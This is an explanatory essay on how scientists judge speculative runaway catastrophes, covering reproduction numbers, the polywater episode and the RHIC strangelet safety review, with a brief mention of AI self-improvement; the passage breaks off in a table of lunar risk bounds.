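# How scientists should weigh speculative self-propagating catastrophes: polywater, strangelets, vacuum decay, prions and self-improving AI

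## What makes a catastrophe self-propagating

A self-propagating mechanism is a process whose products cause more of the same process. When a uranium nucleus splits it releases neutrons, and the neutrons split other uranium nuclei. A person with measles infects others, who go on to infect others again. A process of this kind that keeps growing without further input from outside, until it meets a limit, is a runaway. Fires and epidemics are familiar runaways, and nobody doubts that they happen. The harder cases are those in which someone warns of a runaway that no one has ever seen, with an end point so bad that waiting to find out is unattractive. Scientists have had to judge several such warnings, and five of them show how differently a warning can turn out:

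- Polywater was a supposed new form of water that some people in the late 1960s feared would convert ordinary water on contact, as the fictional ice-nine does in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, and it did not exist.
- Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter rich in strange quarks, and the fear was that a particle collider might make one that would absorb ordinary nuclei and convert them.
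- Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change of empty space itself into a more stable state, which would spread from its starting point at the speed of light.
- Prions are misfolded proteins that make normal copies of the same protein misfold, and biologists doubted them for years before accepting that they are real and cause mad cow disease.
- Recursive self-improvement is AI systems improving AI systems, so that each generation helps to build a better next one, and whether it will run away is still an open question.

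### Large accidents and spreading ones

Plenty of disasters reach an enormous scale without propagating themselves. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sort catastrophes by how they grow after the first moment at which people could react. An asteroid strike is already large at that moment. A nuclear war that starts with a faulty warning system grows in one or two huge steps, because a chain of command exists to turn a few people's decision into a war; they call this leverage. An epidemic grows in many moderate steps, which they call cascading, and that is the usual pattern of a self-propagating catastrophe. (They leave open where sudden self-improvement in AI would fall: leverage if a single algorithmic advance set it off, otherwise perhaps a very rapid cascade.)

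Worldwide reach is a poor test of whether a catastrophe is self-propagating, because dust and toxins can travel the globe on wind and water without replicating, as Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) point out in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*. A cloud of dust thins as it travels and no new dust forms, whereas a virus multiplies as it spreads because every host makes more of it.

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 involved both a self-propagating process and harm that did not propagate itself. A runaway chain reaction in the core caused a surge of power that blew the reactor apart. The fallout crossed borders, but radioactive caesium does not make more caesium. The chain reaction could not spread beyond the reactor's fuel, so the possible size of a self-propagating catastrophe depends heavily on what the process feeds on. Reactor fuel is scarce, and people keep it in known places. Polywater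 would have fed on water, a strangelet would feed on atomic nuclei, and vacuum decay would need only space.

### The reproduction number

The reproduction number is the average number of new events that each event causes. When it is above one, each generation of events is larger than the last, and when it is below one, the generations shrink until the process dies out. Demographers first used the number to count offspring, and epidemiologists borrowed it to count infections (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019, *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*). *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research.

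The critical condition is what a mechanism needs to run away rather than die out. For a simple chain, that means a reproduction number above one. In uranium-235, each fission releases 2.43 neutrons on average, but some escape from the fuel and others enter nuclei that do not split. If each neutron has a chance *p* of causing another fission, the reproduction number is 2.43 × *p*, which reaches one when *p* is about 41 per cent. At 41 per cent the number is 0.996 and the reaction dies out, while at 42 per cent it is 1.02 and the reaction grows.

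Compounding does the rest. A process that starts at some size has, after *n* generations, that size multiplied by the reproduction number *n* times over. Here are three cases, with each figure a multiple of the starting size:

| Reproduction number | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | about 0.00004 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
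| 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.7 | about 21,000 |

The top and bottom rows start from numbers that differ by two per cent, and after 1,000 generations the results differ by a factor of nearly five hundred million. But after ten generations the results are 0.90 and 1.10, a gap that noisy data could easily hide, so someone watching the early stages might not be able to tell which process they were seeing.

A small error in the estimate can therefore reverse the conclusion when the true value is near one, but hardly matters when it is far from one. Delamater and colleagues cite a 2017 review whose feasible estimates for measles, one of the best-studied diseases, ran from 3.7 to 203.3, a more than fiftyfold range. Measles spreads among susceptible people at any value in that range, but a fiftyfold range from 0.4 to 20 would leave open whether an outbreak could happen. Better mathematics does not remove the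 problem, since few of the methods for calculating the number from a model agree with each other, according to *The Failure of R0*. For a mechanism that nobody has observed, there are no cases to count, so a reassuring estimate deserves trust only if it is far below one.

The reproduction number also doesn't measure speed. It is the average number of new cases each case causes, and those might follow within a day or after several months. In a nuclear reactor, most neutrons from a fission emerge at once, but a small share, 0.65 per cent for uranium-235, emerge seconds or even minutes later, when fission products decay. At a reproduction number of 1.001, the reactor's power takes about 57 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7. Without the delayed neutrons, the same growth would take a tenth of a second, which is too fast for an operator to control, even though the reproduction number is the same.

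A reproduction number above one does not guarantee that any particular start will take off, because it is an average and the first event may by luck cause no others. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the simplest assumption, a single event with a reproduction number of 1.01 sets off a lasting chain only about one time in fifty. A dozen starts that died out would therefore be unsurprising whether the true number was 0.99 or 1.01.

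Real growth also meets limits. Growth by a factor of 1.01 per generation would give about 4 × 10²¹ times the starting size after 5,000 generations, but most processes would run out of material long before that. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* explains that infections grow exponentially only while the drop in the number of susceptible people is negligible. After that, each case leads to fewer new ones because there are fewer people left to infect. In the simplest model, an initial reproduction number of two falls to one when half the population is immune. In a fission bomb, the heat from the chain reaction drives the core apart and ends the reaction before all the fuel is used.

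Anyone who warns of a runaway process should be able to say roughly where it would stop. The fact that all growth has limits does not by itself rebut the warning, because an epidemic that stops only after infecting half the population has also reached a limit.

### Four claims in one fear

A warning about a self-propagating catastrophe can sound like a single claim. It contains at least four:

1. The thing can exist.
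2. People can make it.
3. It spreads outside the laboratory.
4. Nothing stops it in time.

Each of the four questions needs separate evidence. Theory, or a sample that survives independent tests, may help show whether the hazard is possible. Whether it can be produced depends on the particular machine or recipe and how much it yields. Whether it would spread depends on whether its reproduction number stays above one in real conditions, with impurities, heat and dilution. Whether it could be stopped depends on how fast it spreads, how soon anyone would notice, and what they could then do.

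Physicists analysed the strangelet scenario in much the same way before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine in New York State that smashes gold nuclei together, opened. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, listed four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to pose a danger, a collision would have to be able to produce such a lump, and the lump would have to be negatively charged, because a positive one would repel ordinary nuclei. The first two conditions concern whether such lumps can exist, the third whether the collider can make one, and the fourth whether it would spread.

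*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes a similar chain of conditions, in which the existence of strangelets is "conceivable" and their creation at the collider "exceedingly unlikely". The two statements are compatible, but people who hear only one of them will form opposite impressions of the danger, depending on which one they hear.

Splitting the fear into four claims also lets us calculate how likely it is to come true. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues calculate the probability of extinction by multiplying the chance that a catastrophe starts, the chance that it then becomes global, and the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. The probabilities of the four claims multiply in the same way. If each claim has a one in ten chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is one in ten thousand.

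The four claims are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities can understate the danger. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the underlying physics contains an undiscovered mistake that would make all four claims true. Then the danger is at least one in a thousand, ten times the result of the multiplication.

The argument for a self-propagating catastrophe depends on four claims, so a doubter has to refute only one. That is fair if the refutation is solid. But evidence for the claims can arrive in any order, and people may still doubt the first claim after the third has clearly come true. Prion diseases were in roughly this position for years, visibly spreading while biologists still disputed what carried them.

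The fourth claim gets the least attention, perhaps because it is partly about people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that cascading catastrophes usually offer more chances to respond than other kinds, and that an early response can be far more effective than a late one. With a reproduction number of two, stopping the process three generations sooner leaves an eighth as many new cases in the final generation. They add that the response can fail if the threat makes cooperation harder, doesn't look like a threat (a pathogen with a long incubation period spreads before anyone falls ill), or moves too fast. Vacuum decay is the extreme case of speed, since no warning signal could outrun it.

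### False alarms, misses and dangers that happen once

A false alarm is a warning about a danger that does not exist or would not have done the harm people feared. A miss is a real danger that people dismissed or acted on too late. Given the same evidence, a lower threshold for acting tends to produce fewer misses and more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how probable the danger is and how bad each kind of error would be.

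A false alarm is not necessarily a mistake. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, some physicists were concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counts it as a risk that was present at the time, because people have to decide based on what they know. By that standard, the physicists were right to check. By the same standard, someone who dismisses a warning for bad reasons is merely lucky if it turns out to be false.

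With most hazards, people learn by trial and error how much caution they need. Bostrom mentions car accidents, poisonous foods, Chernobyl and the chemical disaster at Bhopal, all of which killed people but left survivors who could change the rules. He argues that this method fails for a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently cripples it, because nobody gets to apply the lesson. Avin and colleagues similarly object that disaster planning usually relies on recovery and compensation, which assume a second chance.

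A thousand safe runs of an experiment show, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance of disaster per run is below about three in a thousand. That limit might be acceptable if the disaster were a laboratory fire, but not if it would kill everyone. Yet refusing every experiment also carries a risk, because some would have led to protection against other dangers.

The solution is to test the separate claims without causing the whole event, which is sometimes possible even for the critical condition. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, did this when they estimated critical masses. A lump of uranium or plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction still multiplies the neutrons from an outside source, by a factor of 1/(1 − *R*), where *R* is the reproduction number. That factor is ten when *R* is 0.9 and a hundred when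 it is 0.99. By measuring it as they added material, the physicists could estimate the critical mass before they reached it.

The work was still dangerous. Harry Daghlian in 1945 and Louis Slotin in 1946 each accidentally let an assembly go critical at the Los Alamos laboratory, and both died of radiation sickness. But neither chain reaction spread beyond the room where it began, and other people could learn from the accidents. Experimenters have no similar way to approach a strangelet catastrophe or vacuum decay gradually. Chemists who worried about polywater seemed better placed because they had, or thought they had, samples of it.

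## Polywater: a feared substance that did not exist

In 1962 Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in Kostroma, Russia, published a puzzling result from his research on how liquids behave in very narrow spaces. He had sealed pure water in glass capillaries about 0.003 millimetres wide, thinner than a hair. Over a month, according to Penny (1990), in *Nothing but a Dirty Film?*, a second column of liquid about 1.5 millimetres long appeared at the top of some of the tubes, and it was denser than the water below. It grew as the original column shrank, as if water were evaporating from one and condensing into something else on the other.

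A column of that size weighs about ten billionths of a gram. Ordinary chemical analysis could reveal little about so small a sample, and a trace of dirt could make up a large part of it.

Boris Derjaguin (also spelled Deryagin), an eminent Moscow surface chemist, took up the work and soon led it. His group learned to grow the liquid in hours and published ten papers on it by 1966. He believed that contact with the glass or quartz had rearranged the water molecules, and that they kept the new arrangement after leaving the surface. But his group also got similar liquids from acetone, methanol and acetic acid, which should have worried him. In *Polywater*, a review for the Canadian environment department, Manning, Adams and colleagues (1972) pointed out that acetone cannot form the hydrogen bonds that would have to hold a new structure of water together. They suspected that the liquids were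 reacting with the glass.

Derjaguin brought the work to Britain in 1966, at a meeting in Nottingham. He speculated that the modified water was more stable than ordinary water, which implied that all water would eventually change into it, though perhaps very slowly, as diamond changes into graphite. The audience hardly reacted. The premise of the alarm that began three years later therefore came from the substance's main advocate.

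The reported properties of polywater varied a good deal. The table gives the range across five sources: Penny, Physics Today's *Spectra Suggest Anomalous Water is a Stable Polymer of H2O*, Bolander and Kassner's *Cluster Structure Of The Anomalous Liquid Water* (1969), Slate, and a history of polywater from London South Bank University.

| Property | Ordinary water | Reported for polywater |
|---|---|---|
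| Density (grams per cubic centimetre) | 1.0 | 1.01 to 1.4 |
| Viscosity (water = 1) | 1 | 10 to 20 |
| Thermal expansion (water = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Freezing | 0 °C | −30 to −40 °C, to a glassy solid |
| Boiling | 100 °C | about 200 °C, or not even at 500 °C |

A pure liquid has one boiling point at a given pressure, but a solution's boiling point also depends on its concentration. The spread in the table therefore suggested that different laboratories had different mixtures. Mansfield (1971), in *The physical properties of anomalous water*, found no sound evidence that the viscosity or density was abnormal.

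### The polymer

Brian Pethica's group at Unilever repeated the experiments and confirmed some of the results in *Nature* in April 1969. They warned that until someone made more of the liquid, nobody could tell whether it was a new form of water or a dirty solution.

Two months later, Ellis Lippincott, a spectroscopist at the University of Maryland, published a more confident paper in *Science* with Robert Stromberg and others at the National Bureau of Standards. They measured which frequencies of infrared light the liquid absorbed, which depends on its chemical bonds. The pattern matched none of about 100,000 known spectra. When they tested for impurities, they found only traces of sodium and no significant silicon. They concluded that the water molecules had joined into a polymer, perhaps in sheets of linked hexagons, and named it polywater. In ordinary water, a hydrogen atom sits close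 to one oxygen atom and is weakly attracted to another. In the proposed polymer, it would sit midway between the two, with a bond energy of 60 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 4 for an ordinary hydrogen bond.

The team also gave a density of 1.39, which they inferred from how strongly the liquid bent light, without weighing any of it. They calculated how dense water would have to be to bend light that much. This calculation assumed that the liquid was water, so the result could not be evidence that it was.

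Two rival groups told Physics Today that nobody had made more than one sample in the same capillary, which suggested to them that the surface was releasing something into the water. This was a good objection and easy to test by reusing a capillary, since a surface that sheds soluble material should eventually run out, while one that only catalyses a change should keep working. Lippincott replied that he had used each tube once for convenience and saw no reason why a tube could not be used repeatedly.

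### Donahoe's letter

Frank Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, wrote to *Nature* in October 1969. He reasoned that if polywater is the more stable form, ordinary water is only metastable, meaning it persists only because it has no easy path to the lower-energy arrangement. Similarly, water cooled below 0 °C can remain liquid until an ice crystal gives it a pattern to freeze onto. Donahoe feared that specks of polywater loose in the soil would seed the conversion of ordinary water, leaving the Earth "a reasonable facsimile of Venus". According to Slate, he thought Venus had lost its water the same way.

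In passages quoted in the podcast episode *The Doomsday Water* (Lamb and McCormick, 2026), he called polywater "the most dangerous material on earth" and told laboratories to "treat it as the most deadly virus until its safety is established". He would accept only positive evidence of safety, which meant finding a natural process that breaks the polymer down.

Readers already knew the mechanism from Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* (1963). Ice-nine stays solid up to 114 °F (about 46 °C), and near the end of the book a piece falls into the sea. Lamb and McCormick retell, without vouching for it, a story that the idea began with Irving Langmuir, a Nobel-winning chemist at General Electric, who suggested it to H. G. Wells. Vonnegut's brother worked at General Electric, and Vonnegut used the idea after Langmuir and Wells had both died. The novel made Donahoe's scenario easy to picture, but that is not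 evidence that it could happen.

Of the four claims in a fear of this kind, Donahoe could take the first two from respectable journals: chemists had reported that polywater existed and that they could make it. The other two, that it would spread outside the laboratory and that nothing would stop it in time, rested on assumptions of his own:

- Polywater would have to be more stable than ordinary water in soil and sea, as well as in a laboratory capillary.
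- A speck of it would have to convert water on its own, although every sample so far had needed a solid surface such as glass or quartz.
- The conversion would have to outpace anything in nature that broke polywater down.
- The specks would have to be new to the planet.

### Why the oceans were still water

*Nature* soon published three replies, from J. D. Bernal and colleagues, Douglas Everett and two colleagues, and a correspondent named Anderson. Bernal, a celebrated crystallographer, firmly believed in polywater, so at least one of Donahoe's critics agreed with him that it existed. According to Lamb and McCormick's summary, the critics made two arguments.

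The first was that experimenters had already seen polywater touch ordinary water without converting it. This matters for the critical condition because a nucleus that converts nothing has a reproduction number of zero. But the samples were few and the experiments short, so the observation was stronger evidence against fast conversion than against slow conversion.

However, Fedyakin's strange column really had grown at the expense of ordinary water. This happened because dissolved material lowers the rate at which water evaporates, so in a closed tube water moves from the pure column to the solution. Manning and colleagues noticed that Derjaguin's later measurements looked much like those of a solution absorbing moisture. Such a column gains water but no new dissolved material, so it becomes more dilute as it grows.

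The second argument was that quartz with fine pores and cracks is common in nature, so polywater must have formed there many times, yet the oceans had not turned into it. Physicists later made the same kind of natural-experiment argument about colliders, inferring safety from the many times a process has already happened in nature without disaster.

The argument was strong for polywater because the recipe was so simple. Derjaguin and Fedyakin had reported anomalous liquids in open capillaries at a relative humidity above 93 per cent, and Derjaguin's group later reported droplets on flat quartz. Stromberg got his after about 18 hours. Damp air has been in contact with freshly broken quartz for billions of years. If polywater converted ordinary water quickly, no ordinary water would be left, and if conversion were as slow as Derjaguin had suggested, it was not an emergency.

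This dilemma would not apply to a substance whose first nucleus was so hard to form that nature had never made one, but which converted water quickly after that. Ice-nine works like that in the novel. Polywater was supposed to grow overnight in a damp laboratory tube, so it was not hard to form. Some researchers even thought that natural polywater explained why clay is plastic and how winter wheat survives in frozen ground, which would mean that the nuclei Donahoe feared were already in the soil.

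Sceptics used the same fact to argue against the existence of polywater. The chemist Joel Hildebrand remarked in 1970 that if silica catalysed the formation of polywater, it was hard to see why any ordinary water remained. According to Atlas Obscura, the physicist Richard Feynman asked why no animal had evolved to drink water and live on the energy released as it turned into polywater. The survival of ordinary water shows only that polywater did not exist, was not more stable than ordinary water, or converted it too slowly to matter. Any of these was enough to answer Donahoe, but none explained what was in the tubes.

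### Sweat, sodium and silica

Denis Rousseau, a young researcher at the University of Southern California, and his supervisor, Sergio Porto, grew some polywater and aimed a laser at it to measure its spectrum. The sample burned to a black char, which water does not do. In March 1970 they reported in *Science* that their samples contained between 20 and 60 per cent sodium, along with potassium, chlorine and other impurities.

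At a meeting at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania that year, Lippincott admitted that he had trouble repeating his results and that impurities were a problem. Derjaguin did not concede and, according to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), told the audience that he could not answer for other people's bad results.

But critics had already challenged him to let impartial scientists test the liquid, and he had given 25 of his samples to another institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. *Doubts about Polywater*, published in Time in October 1970, reports that the institute found heavy contamination with organic compounds, including fats that occur in human perspiration. Penny dates the analysis to 1968. If that is right, the evidence that should have ended the alarm existed a year before Donahoe wrote, but it was published in a Russian magazine that few Western chemists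 read.

Rousseau, by then at Bell Labs, followed up on the hint. He played a hard game of handball, wrung out his T-shirt, dried the sweat to a gummy residue and put it in an infrared spectrometer. Its spectrum closely resembled that of polywater. *Science* published the comparison in January 1971.

A matching spectrum is suggestive, but another of Rousseau's experiments gave clearer evidence. He made polywater from heavy water, in which deuterium, a form of hydrogen with twice the mass, replaces ordinary hydrogen. Bonds to deuterium vibrate at roughly three-quarters of the frequency of bonds to ordinary hydrogen, so the spectrum of a true polymer of water should have shifted. Rousseau found the same absorption as before, which meant that the substance absorbing the light was not a polymer of the water he had used.

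Other evidence suggested that the contamination came from the glass tubes. Researchers who tried to make polywater in polyethylene instead of glass always failed, according to Robert Davis, a chemist at Purdue University who worked with Rousseau. Early work also showed that the residue shrank with repeated washing, as expected if the glass released a limited supply. For Battelle's *Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials* (1972), a report to the US military, chemists washed about 500 Pyrex capillaries fifteen times, until the water left no residue that they could weigh. The chemists concluded that most "anomalous water" was material extracted from glass or left behind when water evaporated. When researchers elsewhere repeated the original experiments with thoroughly cleaned glassware, the strange properties did not appear.

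Derjaguin and his colleague Nikolai Churaev conceded in *Nature* in August 1973 that impurities, not polymeric water, caused the properties. That October, Physics Today's *Anomalous water an end to the anomaly* reported that they had found silicon or other impurities in even the cleanest samples.

Sweat probably does not explain all the polywater results. Manning and colleagues made their own anomalous water and concluded that it was mainly dissolved silica. London South Bank University's history calls sweat a very unlikely cause of the original Soviet results, though a possible one in samples that people later prepared in a hurry. But quartz did not seem soluble enough to supply the amounts of silica required, and Penny notes that this was still unexplained in 1981. Rousseau's samples contained a lot of sodium and hardly any silicon, while others contained only silica, so the name "polywater"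 had covered water with several kinds of contamination.

### Whether the warning was unreasonable

Scientists published more than 500 papers on polywater between 1962 and 1974, nearly 100 of them in 1970. The retraction came eleven years after Fedyakin's first report, but the polymer theory lost most of its support within about eighteen months of the *Science* paper that proposed it.

Nearly all that effort concerned the first of two errors, the belief that polywater existed. The second error was the fear that it would spread, which required that belief but did not follow from it. Bernal made only the first error, and Donahoe made both. Someone could also have doubted that polywater existed and still thought it worth handling carefully until the chemistry was clear. Lippincott came close to this position in December 1969, when he told Time that he thought the danger was slight but that scientists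 should be careful until they knew more.

Donahoe's request was more modest than his language. He asked for proof of safety before commercial production, not an end to research, and biologists study even deadly viruses in sealed rooms. The world's supply of polywater would have filled little more than a thimble, so containing it would have cost almost nothing. His premise came from leading chemists, none of whom had yet published a thorough chemical analysis. Given the evidence available in October 1969, it was fair for him to raise the question publicly.

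He was wrong to accept only a natural process that destroys polywater as evidence of safety. That excluded the best evidence available, which was that the world was full of wet quartz and its water was still ordinary. His critics soon pointed this out, and he could have thought of it himself. He also took the polymer's existence as settled, when testing it was the surest way to find out whether there was anything to fear. Manning and colleagues classed his letter as science fiction, which seems harsh for an argument that took the experts' own claims seriously, but he had far too little evidence to call polywater "the most dangerous material on earth".

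The alarm did little harm, far less than the false discovery itself. Stromberg received letters accusing him of destroying the world, and newspapers got a more dramatic story. The research continued, and the Pentagon's research agency gave a Boston firm $75,000 to mass-produce polywater. Distillations puts the total spent on polywater research in the millions of dollars.

### "Pathological science"

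Polywater came to be called "pathological science", a term from a 1953 talk by Langmuir, the chemist in the ice-nine story. He used it for cases in which honest researchers persuade themselves of effects that are not there. Langmuir died in 1957, and the talk circulated as photocopies until it was published in 1989 (Cromer, *Pathological Science*, 1993). Two of his signs of pathological science, quoted in Chapman University's *Deans Diversion Pathological Science* (2015), are that supporters answer criticism with ad hoc excuses and that the share of supporters rises to about half, then falls away to nothing.

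Rousseau applied the label to polywater in 1992, in American Scientist's *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, alongside cold fusion and the claim that a substance keeps its effect after being diluted until no molecules of it remain. He argued that in such cases the effect is barely measurable and supporters keep putting off the experiment that could prove them wrong. Parts of the polywater story fit this description well. Theorists were calculating the polymer's structure before anyone had shown that the samples were water, and Derjaguin claimed that only other people's samples were dirty, which could have let him dismiss any contrary result.

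Henry Bauer (2002), in *‘Pathological Science’ is not Scientific Misconduct*, argues that the term "pathological science" has no clear definition and that the research practices in the polywater affair were hard to distinguish from those behind real revolutions in science. The record gives him some support. Derjaguin handed over his samples, Lippincott and Stromberg published an analysis confirming the contamination within months of Rousseau's sweat paper, and Derjaguin eventually retracted in print. The label may also have done harm, since London South Bank University's account suggests that young scientists avoided research on the structure of water for years for fear of ridicule.

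Bauer's objection matters most while a dispute is still open. Nobody can tell that support has peaked until it has fallen, and a true discovery may also begin with a faint effect and a stubborn advocate. But chemists could already test the specific complaints about polywater in 1969, by checking whether a used capillary would work a second time or whether the spectrum would shift in heavy water. They did not first have to decide whether Derjaguin's science was pathological.

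## Strangelets: how physicists judged a collider safe

Chemists settled the polywater question by testing their samples. Nobody has had a sample of strange matter, so physicists had to judge its dangers from theory and from similar collisions in nature.

Protons and neutrons are made of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier, and the particles that contain it normally decay within about a nanosecond. But in very dense matter, strange quarks could be stable. No two identical quarks can occupy the same quantum state, so quarks packed closely together must fill states of higher and higher energy. If some of them turn into strange quarks, they can drop into low-energy states that were empty. This may happen under the pressure inside neutron stars. Arnold Bodmer in 1971 and Edward Witten in 1984 suggested that the resulting "strange matter" might be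 stable even without that pressure.

If strange matter were more stable than ordinary nuclear matter, ordinary nuclei would only be metastable, just as Donahoe believed ordinary water was metastable relative to polywater. Nuclei would survive because changing a single quark into a strange quark raises the energy of the nucleus, and dozens of quarks would have to change at once to reach the more stable state. A strangelet might make that conversion easier.

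### How a strangelet could grow

A strangelet's danger depends on its electric charge. An up quark has a charge of +2/3 and a down or strange quark has −1/3, so equal numbers of the three would have no net charge. Since strange quarks are heavier, a strangelet would probably contain slightly fewer of them and have a positive charge. It would then repel other nuclei, attract electrons and remain harmlessly in the collider wall, like the nucleus of an exotic atom.

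A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues describe how it would fall into a nearby nucleus and absorb several protons and neutrons, releasing energy. The protons would briefly make it positive, but if strange matter is most stable with a negative charge, it would capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb the next nucleus. By the time it had the mass of a million protons, a cloud of positrons (the antimatter counterparts of electrons) would surround it. The positrons would destroy the electrons of any atom it touched and expose the nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no barrier to further growth.

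Dar, De Rújula and Heinz follow the process further in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). At about 0.3 billionths of a gram, the strangelet would be too heavy for solid matter to hold up and would sink to the centre of the Earth. Once it was larger than an atom, gravity and the motion of the surrounding atoms could bring it more matter, whatever its charge. It might end up with the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres.

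A collider could start such a catastrophe only if all four conditions listed by Jaffe and colleagues held: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last, a collision can make one, and the lump is negatively charged. The lump would have to survive for at least ten billionths of a second, long enough to cross the apparatus and reach solid matter, and then come to rest without breaking up. The charge at which it is most stable would also have to stay negative as it grew.

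### The letter and the committee

Physicists had considered a similar danger in the 1970s. Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick suggested that nuclear matter might have an abnormal, denser state, just as a laboratory at Berkeley was preparing to compress nuclei in an accelerator called the Bevalac. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recounts that a committee including Lee met for a day and a half in 1978 and agreed unanimously that no dangerous matter would form. The members gave theoretical reasons and also pointed out that cosmic rays of similar energy had struck the Moon for billions of years without converting it into abnormal matter. Their one-page report never circulated widely, and the laboratory director's office later had no record of it.

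In March 1999 Scientific American described plans for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and in July it printed letters from worried readers. One of them, Walter Wagner, asked whether the machine might make a small black hole. Frank Wilczek, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, replied that this was "incredible", but that there was "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making strangelets. He said that strangelets would not be aggressive and that a doomsday scenario was not plausible, but he also compared them to ice-nine. Dar and colleagues suspected that this comparison had set off the alarm.

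On 18 July the Sunday Times in London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, appointed the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek to review the possible disasters. By October they had concluded that existing evidence, theory or both firmly ruled out all the disasters.

### The theoretical case

Jaffe and colleagues thought each of their four conditions unlikely. Strange matter is stable in their models only if a parameter that represents the energy needed to confine quarks is lower than physicists usually assume. Small lumps are less stable than large ones because their surface adds energy, as it does in light nuclei. Lumps lighter than 10 to 30 nucleons (protons or neutrons) would probably fall apart. Stronger forces between the quarks could make a lump's charge negative but would also make the lump less stable.

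Making a strangelet looked even harder. A collision between gold nuclei produces a fireball whose particles typically have energies of 100 million electronvolts or more, while a strangelet's binding energy would be only tens of millions. Physicists compared this to making an ice cube in a furnace. A dangerous strangelet, which would be negatively charged, would also need more strange quarks than a harmless, positively charged one of the same size. At a mass of 20 nucleons, a strangelet with a charge of −1 would contain 22 strange quarks, while one with a charge of +4 would contain 12.

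Physicists estimated how often collisions would make strangelets using two models fitted to data from the AGS, an older Brookhaven accelerator. In the first, a strangelet forms when particles from the collision happen to stick together. Each extra nucleon cuts the yield to about a fiftieth, and each unit of strangeness cuts it to about a fifth, so a strangelet with the mass of 20 nucleons, 16 units of strangeness and a charge of +2 would appear once in about 10⁴³ collisions. The second model treats the fireball as a hot gas in equilibrium and gives a rate of one in 2 × 10²⁷ collisions for the same strangelet. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so even the second rate implies only about a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of making one. Both models predicted lower rates at RHIC's higher energy.

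One proposed mechanism, called distillation, might not follow this pattern. A droplet of free quarks could shed strange antiquarks as it cooled and keep the strange quarks. This requires a droplet that has a large surplus of quarks over antiquarks and evaporates slowly, but experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, suggested that the droplets expand and cool rapidly.

The direct searches gave much weaker limits than the models. *Negatively Charged Strangelet Search using the E864 Spectrometer at the AGS* reports no clear evidence of negative strangelets, with upper limits of about ten per billion central collisions for a charge of −1 and four per billion for a charge of −2. *Search for Strange Quark Matter Produced in Relativistic Heavy Ion Collisions* also reports no strangelet with a charge of −2, in a larger sample of 13.8 billion central collisions. If a tenth of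 RHIC's collisions were equally central, RHIC could still have produced about a hundred dangerous strangelets at rates just below the earlier limits. Ruling out even one by experiment would have required far more collisions than these searches examined. Dar and colleagues noted that a CERN experiment called NA50 had already gathered about ten times as many lead collisions as RHIC planned for its ten years, without destroying the Earth. But those collisions were at a lower energy and in a stationary target.

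### The Moon as a detector

Far more collisions had occurred in nature than in any laboratory, some of them at RHIC's energy or above. Suppose that a type of collision has occurred *N* times in nature without disaster. The chance of disaster per collision is then probably not much more than 1/*N*, so a laboratory that produces *n* of them faces a total risk of at most about *n*/*N*. If only a share *s* of the natural collisions would have revealed the danger, the limit rises to *n*/(*s* × *N*). This is the simplest form of the natural-experiment argument, and most disputes about it concern *s* and which events to count in *N*.

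Iron nuclei are common in cosmic rays, and they strike iron in the Moon's soil because the Moon has no atmosphere to stop them. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that about 10²⁸ sufficiently energetic collisions between iron nuclei had occurred on the Moon's surface in five billion years. RHIC was planned to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so *n*/*N*, the ratio of planned collisions to past ones, is 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

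But a strangelet made on the Moon might not survive. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so the products can be almost at rest. On the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and most products fly onward at high speed and may break up when they hit other nuclei. The committee's formula gives a strangelet with the mass of 20 nucleons and a charge of −1 about a one in six chance of stopping intact if it starts at 10 per cent of the speed of light, and less than a one in a thousand chance if it starts at 20 per cent. The committee expected strangelets to form mainly among the slow-moving debris of the struck nucleus, and estimated that between one in a thousand and one in ten million would survive. It used the lowest figure, one in ten million, which raises the limit to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

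The limit also depends on whether iron can substitute for gold, and whether a lower-energy collision is as good a test as one at RHIC's energy. The table gives the results for four choices, where "gold" includes other heavy nuclei. Each bound in the first version is one divided by the number of survivors.

| Collisions on the Moon | Strangelets made there for each one at RHIC | Survivors | Risk bound, first version | Risk bound, revised |
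|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10¹¹ | 10⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
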